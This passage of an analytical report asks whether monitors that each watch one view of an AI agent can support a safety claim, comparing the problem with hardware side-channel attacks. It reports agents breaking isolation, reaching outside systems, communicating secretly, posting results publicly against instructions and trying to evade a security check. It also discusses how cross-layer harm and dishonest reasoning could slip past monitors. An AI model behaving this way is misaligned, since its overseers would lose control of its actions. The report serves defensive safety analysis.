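| Commands | Requests to open the template, run the tests and restart the site |
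| Code | The new lines of the template |
| System records | The programs that started and the files they opened |
| Network records | A connection to the site's own database |

Stated reasoning, or chain of thought, is text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Unlike the other four views, it doesn't belong to any layer of the computer. A developer who runs the model can also read its internal activity, the numbers it computes to produce each word. None of these views includes the temperature of the processor or the charge in a memory cell.

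### An argument in four premises

The hardware cases suggest an argument about monitors of this kind:

1. Some harmful acts show no harm in any single view that somebody watches.
2. A capable agent could find such an act and carry it out.
3. Monitors judge each view separately.
4. Nothing else would stop the act.

If all four are true, single-layer monitoring isn't enough by itself to support a claim that the agent is safe.

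The argument is about what a developer can justifiably claim, so the developer has to show that at least one premise is false or very unlikely, and a critic doesn't have to prove them all. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes how a developer might make such a claim with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk that other safety-critical industries already use. OpenAI treats safety cases as an aspiration, because it is hard to make one as rigorous for an AI model as for an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

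Suppose a developer is certain of premise 1 and gives premise 2 a 10% chance, premise 3 a 50% chance and premise 4 a 20% chance, each time assuming that the earlier premises hold. The chance that all four are true is then 1%. That may be acceptable for an agent that repairs websites, but not for one that runs a power station. Copies of one model have the same abilities, so if one copy of the agent can carry out the act, probably all of them can. The developer therefore can't treat a thousand copies as a thousand independent risks.

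### Harm that no single view shows

Premise 1 is well supported for computers in general. In a Spectre attack, the harm becomes visible only when somebody considers the program's rules together with the processor's internal workings. Premise 1 is also easier to satisfy than Ruthenis's claim about every layer, because premise 1 concerns only the views somebody watches.

Unlike older monitors, a language model that reads only commands can suspect harms that can't be described in terms of commands alone, because it has general knowledge of things like microphones, caches and salaries. This doesn't help if a harmless task would produce exactly the same commands. A monitor that acts on vague suspicions will also interrupt a lot of honest work. Web browsers have had this problem with routing attacks, and Princeton CITP names HTTP pinning and Extended Validation certificates among the defences that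 failed.

The evidence from AI agents is less direct. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited use by OpenAI staff, the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests hadn't revealed. OpenAI concluded that each step "can look acceptable on its own" while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

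This harm is spread over time and doesn't have to cross layers. A monitor with a longer memory may be enough to catch it, and OpenAI later built one.

Another incident in the same account comes closer to premise 1. The model had found a faster way to train a small language model for a public contest. It had been told to post the result only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. But the contest rules called for results to be posted on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model posted them there. The post looked like any other entry, and several later record-holders built on it. Seeing anything wrong with it would require comparing it with the original instructions. The example is imperfect, though, because the model first had to break a restriction on outside access, and a monitor of that restriction alone could have detected this.

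So the evidence for premise 1 still comes from hardware. The incidents with agents show that harm can be hard to find in a single action, and that a monitor may need to see an instruction in one place to interpret an event in another.

### Whether an agent could do it

A control protocol already allows for an agent that wants to do harm, so premise 2 is only about ability.

Ruthenis makes the boldest claim, that it is almost impossible for people to build any complicated system that would withstand an attack by a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every respect. He believes many disagreements about this arise because some people think like mathematicians and others like hackers.

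Another writer on the same forum replied that popular articles make computer security look much worse than it is. The writer argued that journalists don't cover failed attacks or organisations that no virus ever reached. Security researchers don't get paid for failed attacks either, and showing that something can be broken is more fun than showing that it can't. The writer added that many hardware attacks, including Rowhammer, require so much that they are nearly worthless in practice, and that success against one system doesn't carry over to the next. This last part relied on an anonymous commenter, whose expertise the writer admitted taking on trust.

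The point about incentives is a good reason to distrust impressions of how often attacks succeed. If a hundred teams each try to break a different product and five succeed, readers will hear mainly about those five. But the five products are still insecure, and premise 2 requires only that some attack exists and that an agent could find it. Impressions are also biased in the other direction, because criminals and intelligence services don't usually publish the attacks that work for them.

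The objection that these attacks are impractical is weaker for AI agents than for satellites or safety controllers. Of the sceptic's conditions for Rowhammer, the hardest to avoid was running code on the target, and an agent that is allowed to run code already meets it. Some agents also have plenty of time, such as OpenAI's long-running models, which may work for hours, days or weeks. An agent would still need to meet the other conditions, including detailed knowledge of the hardware and a target without strong error correction.

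Ruthenis's claim also goes too far. If a proof correctly rules out an attack, even a superintelligence can't carry it out. The proofs for seL4 rule out some attacks, but they don't cover faulty hardware or fine-grained timing, where a superintelligence could look for a way in. His claim is therefore more plausible for a whole machine, chips included, than for every program that runs on one. A third contributor to the discussion thought the absolute odds mattered less than how far each protective measure improves them, and favoured software built with mathematical proofs.

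Ruthenis has since argued in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* that today's methods can produce hacking ability that isn't limited to human level, because training works best where success is easy to check. He thinks this could cause a global disaster but not the end of the world, and writes that hacking's "pinnacle is just not that scary". He also thinks language models are very poor at work that needs new concepts.

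His account leaves it unclear how good models will become at cross-layer attacks. Researchers can easily check whether an attack has recovered a secret, so training should make models better at this sort of task. Many newer processor attacks also extend older ones. But the first person to connect the work a processor discards with a leak through its cache had to see a relation that the usual descriptions of computers left out. That may be closer to the conceptual work he expects models to fail at.

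### What happened in 2026

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, gives strong evidence for premise 2 for software. OpenAI found that its model Astra, with the right tools and access, can discover unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person directing each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed in its "Critical" category for cyber security.

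Reports of actual attacks have been less dramatic. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency found AI had made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that they had exploited no "new or novel" weaknesses. The attackers combined existing hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

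The head of the agency had made a similar point three weeks earlier. According to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), he expected the danger to come from old vulnerabilities that people had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find on an enormous scale. AI was also helping defenders to find and fix flaws, and the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand in a month. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to help hostile groups work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, without much change in their goals.

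Models run by their developers have also mostly used simple methods. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer, most of them by basic means such as reusing passwords or other credentials left exposed.

Agents may be able to do more than these cases show. Criminals have no reason to develop a new attack while old ones still work, and the criminals in the NCSC's November report were not using the strongest models. Similarly, a model that finds an exposed password doesn't need a more difficult attack. Records of easy break-ins therefore don't show what an agent could achieve in a well-protected environment, where it would have fewer easy options.

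On 1 December the NCSC published a more serious assessment of the strongest models, in a post called *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* explains that two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, although nobody had planted a flaw in it. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose less of their equipment to the internet.

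The November and December statements don't contradict each other, because the first was about attacks in the outside world and the second was about ability in a test. Given the December test and the results for Astra, it is unsafe to assume that a frontier agent cannot find new flaws in software. None of this evidence shows an agent discovering a hardware side channel or flipping bits in memory. For hardware, premise 2 remains a reasonable extrapolation, and a developer who wants to deny it would need tests of that ability.

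### Whether monitors judge views separately

Premise 3 is true of many ordinary safeguards. According to OpenAI, safety controls for AI assistants often work on single actions, blocking forbidden ones and prompting the user about sensitive ones. Such a control is easy to run and understand because it needs no memory of earlier actions and no other view of the system.

The premise does not hold for the more elaborate monitoring that OpenAI set out in August 2026, at least for the views that this monitoring covers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a first stage that inspects the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and passes possible problems to automated investigators that use more computing power. These investigators, which are a joint monitor in this report's terms, examine the agent's tool use,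 any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it watches, although the figure varies widely between tasks. Staging keeps that figure down, because the second stage, which needs more computing power, reads only what the first passes on. Suppose a monitor's first stage passes on 95 per cent of harmful runs and 1 per cent of harmless ones, and its second stage raises an alarm for 90 per cent of the harmful runs it receives and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. If the two stages make their mistakes independently, the monitor catches about 86 per cent of harmful runs and raises a false alarm for one harmless run in 10,000. No second stage could raise the detection rate above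 95 per cent, because it never receives the other 5 per cent of harmful runs.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags something worrying. For the most serious alerts, it calls in its safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. That is quick for people who have to read a long record, but an agent can do a lot in half an hour, so its environment has to limit the damage in the meantime.

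The monitor for long-running models also checks an agent's whole course of action, and it can pause the session until the user has reviewed it. OpenAI tested the monitor by recreating a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be low severity. It saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after staff regained access.

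These results are encouraging but limited. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases or the rate of false alarms, and it says the first version interrupted users too often. The situations came from the incidents that prompted the redesign, so they can't show how well the monitor would handle an unfamiliar problem.

A joint monitor can combine only the views it receives. Most monitors of AI agents read text and software events. To include the processor's behaviour, a developer would have to rely on sources such as hardware performance counters, which are noisy and produce false alarms. Premise 3 can therefore still be true for the boundary between software and hardware even if it is false for commands and reasoning.

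### What else would stop the act

No large developer relies on monitoring alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, names four kinds of safeguard: alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend), sandboxing (restricting the files, tools and networks a program can reach), measures that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. If one safeguard fails, OpenAI intends another to prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone who can step in.

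The balance between them changes as a model moves from research to release. The table follows the summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The classifiers in the table are programs that sort requests or actions into safe and dangerous ones.

| Stage | Use of the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
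| Internal deployment | Real work by staff, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Wide use by people and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone during research, so it relies mainly on isolation. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes training and testing environments protected by several barriers. Each task runs in a sandbox inside a virtual machine, and the whole cluster has no internet connection. The company requires that the failure of one task or supporting service should not by itself open a way out. It also uses its own strongest models to test the barriers.

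OpenAI tightened these measures after July 2026, when its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry for the evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another through shared software, not a hardware side channel. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

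A later case shows how the safeguards can make up for each other's failures. According to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training gained limited internet access on 20 September despite its isolation. The monitoring system detected the access within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The task stopped after two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

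In that case the monitor found what the isolation had let through, but people took far longer to act on the alarm than the monitor took to raise it. OpenAI now has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the system that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher hasn't built a stop button into a program. If the control fails, the models stop too.

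Premise 4 is therefore false for many acts, especially in research. An agent with no route to the internet can't send out a file in the usual way, however innocent its commands look. Sending it by sound, heat or radio requires a nearby receiver, which an agent acting alone wouldn't have.

Software isolation is weaker evidence against faults and leaks within a shared machine, because programs in separate virtual machines still use the same chips. To count isolation against premise 4 for attacks such as Spectre and Rowhammer, a developer would have to state which machines the agent shares, with whom, and what protects those machines' caches and memory.

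Safeguards must cover more after the research stage, because models that OpenAI's staff use for real work can reach the internet, the company's internal chat, its source code and parts of its infrastructure. OpenAI regards this access as a large change in risk, and before allowing it, tests the model's alignment and how easy the model is to monitor. For a public release, it adds more tests, including some by outside organisations for the most capable models, and publishes results in a system card. After release, investigators can look for misuse across several accounts, which may reveal harmful work that users have split between them. This happens too late to prevent the first harm but may prevent later harm.

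### Where the comparison with hardware breaks down

Hardware attacks are an imperfect guide to AI agents, and most of the differences help the defender.

Unlike a hard drive, an agent may state its plan, and this weakens premise 1 more than any other fact about agents. Stated reasoning is in ordinary language, which can refer to a secret file and a processor's cache in the same sentence, while the vocabulary of a single layer cannot. A monitor that reads only the reasoning might therefore recognise a cross-layer attack, even though it has a single view.

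OpenAI has seen models reveal their purposes in this way. In one incident, its long-running model said, both to its user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around a security check. The company now assesses how easy a model is to monitor, both during training and before release. A model that writes down its intention to cheat scores better on this than one that cheats without writing anything.

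A control protocol is meant for an agent that may be untrustworthy, so it can't assume that the agent's stated reasoning is complete or honest. Finding a harmful plan in that reasoning is much stronger evidence of danger than finding none is of safety. Reading the model's internal activity may help, since the model doesn't compose it for a reader, but people still have to interpret it correctly.

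Developers can also rerun an agent with a different secret, which is rarely possible with a person or a live computer system. They could make two copies of the agent's environment, put a different dummy password in each, and run the agent in both. If the rest of the input is the same, any consistent difference in the output must come from the password. Language models choose their words partly at random, so developers would have to keep those choices the same in both runs or compare many runs. When OpenAI recreated earlier incidents, the model didn't always misbehave in the same way. The test would also miss any information that leaves the machine by a route nobody records.

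An agent's developer also has more control over the machine than a cloud company, which has to accept its customers' programs. The developer can choose the computer, leave out microphones and loudspeakers, and give each agent its own hardware. The developer can also limit the agent to a few approved operations, so that it no longer meets the sceptic's condition about running code. Even a very capable agent can't use equipment that has been left out, and these measures work even if nobody has thought of the particular attack.

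Human review, isolation and limits on running code are hardest to apply where agents are most useful. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI once had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids, and no person can review every action in work on that scale. Giving each agent its own computer would take 10,000 computers. OpenAI says stricter isolation has already brought "great cost and delays" to its research. A programming agent that couldn't run code couldn't test its own work.
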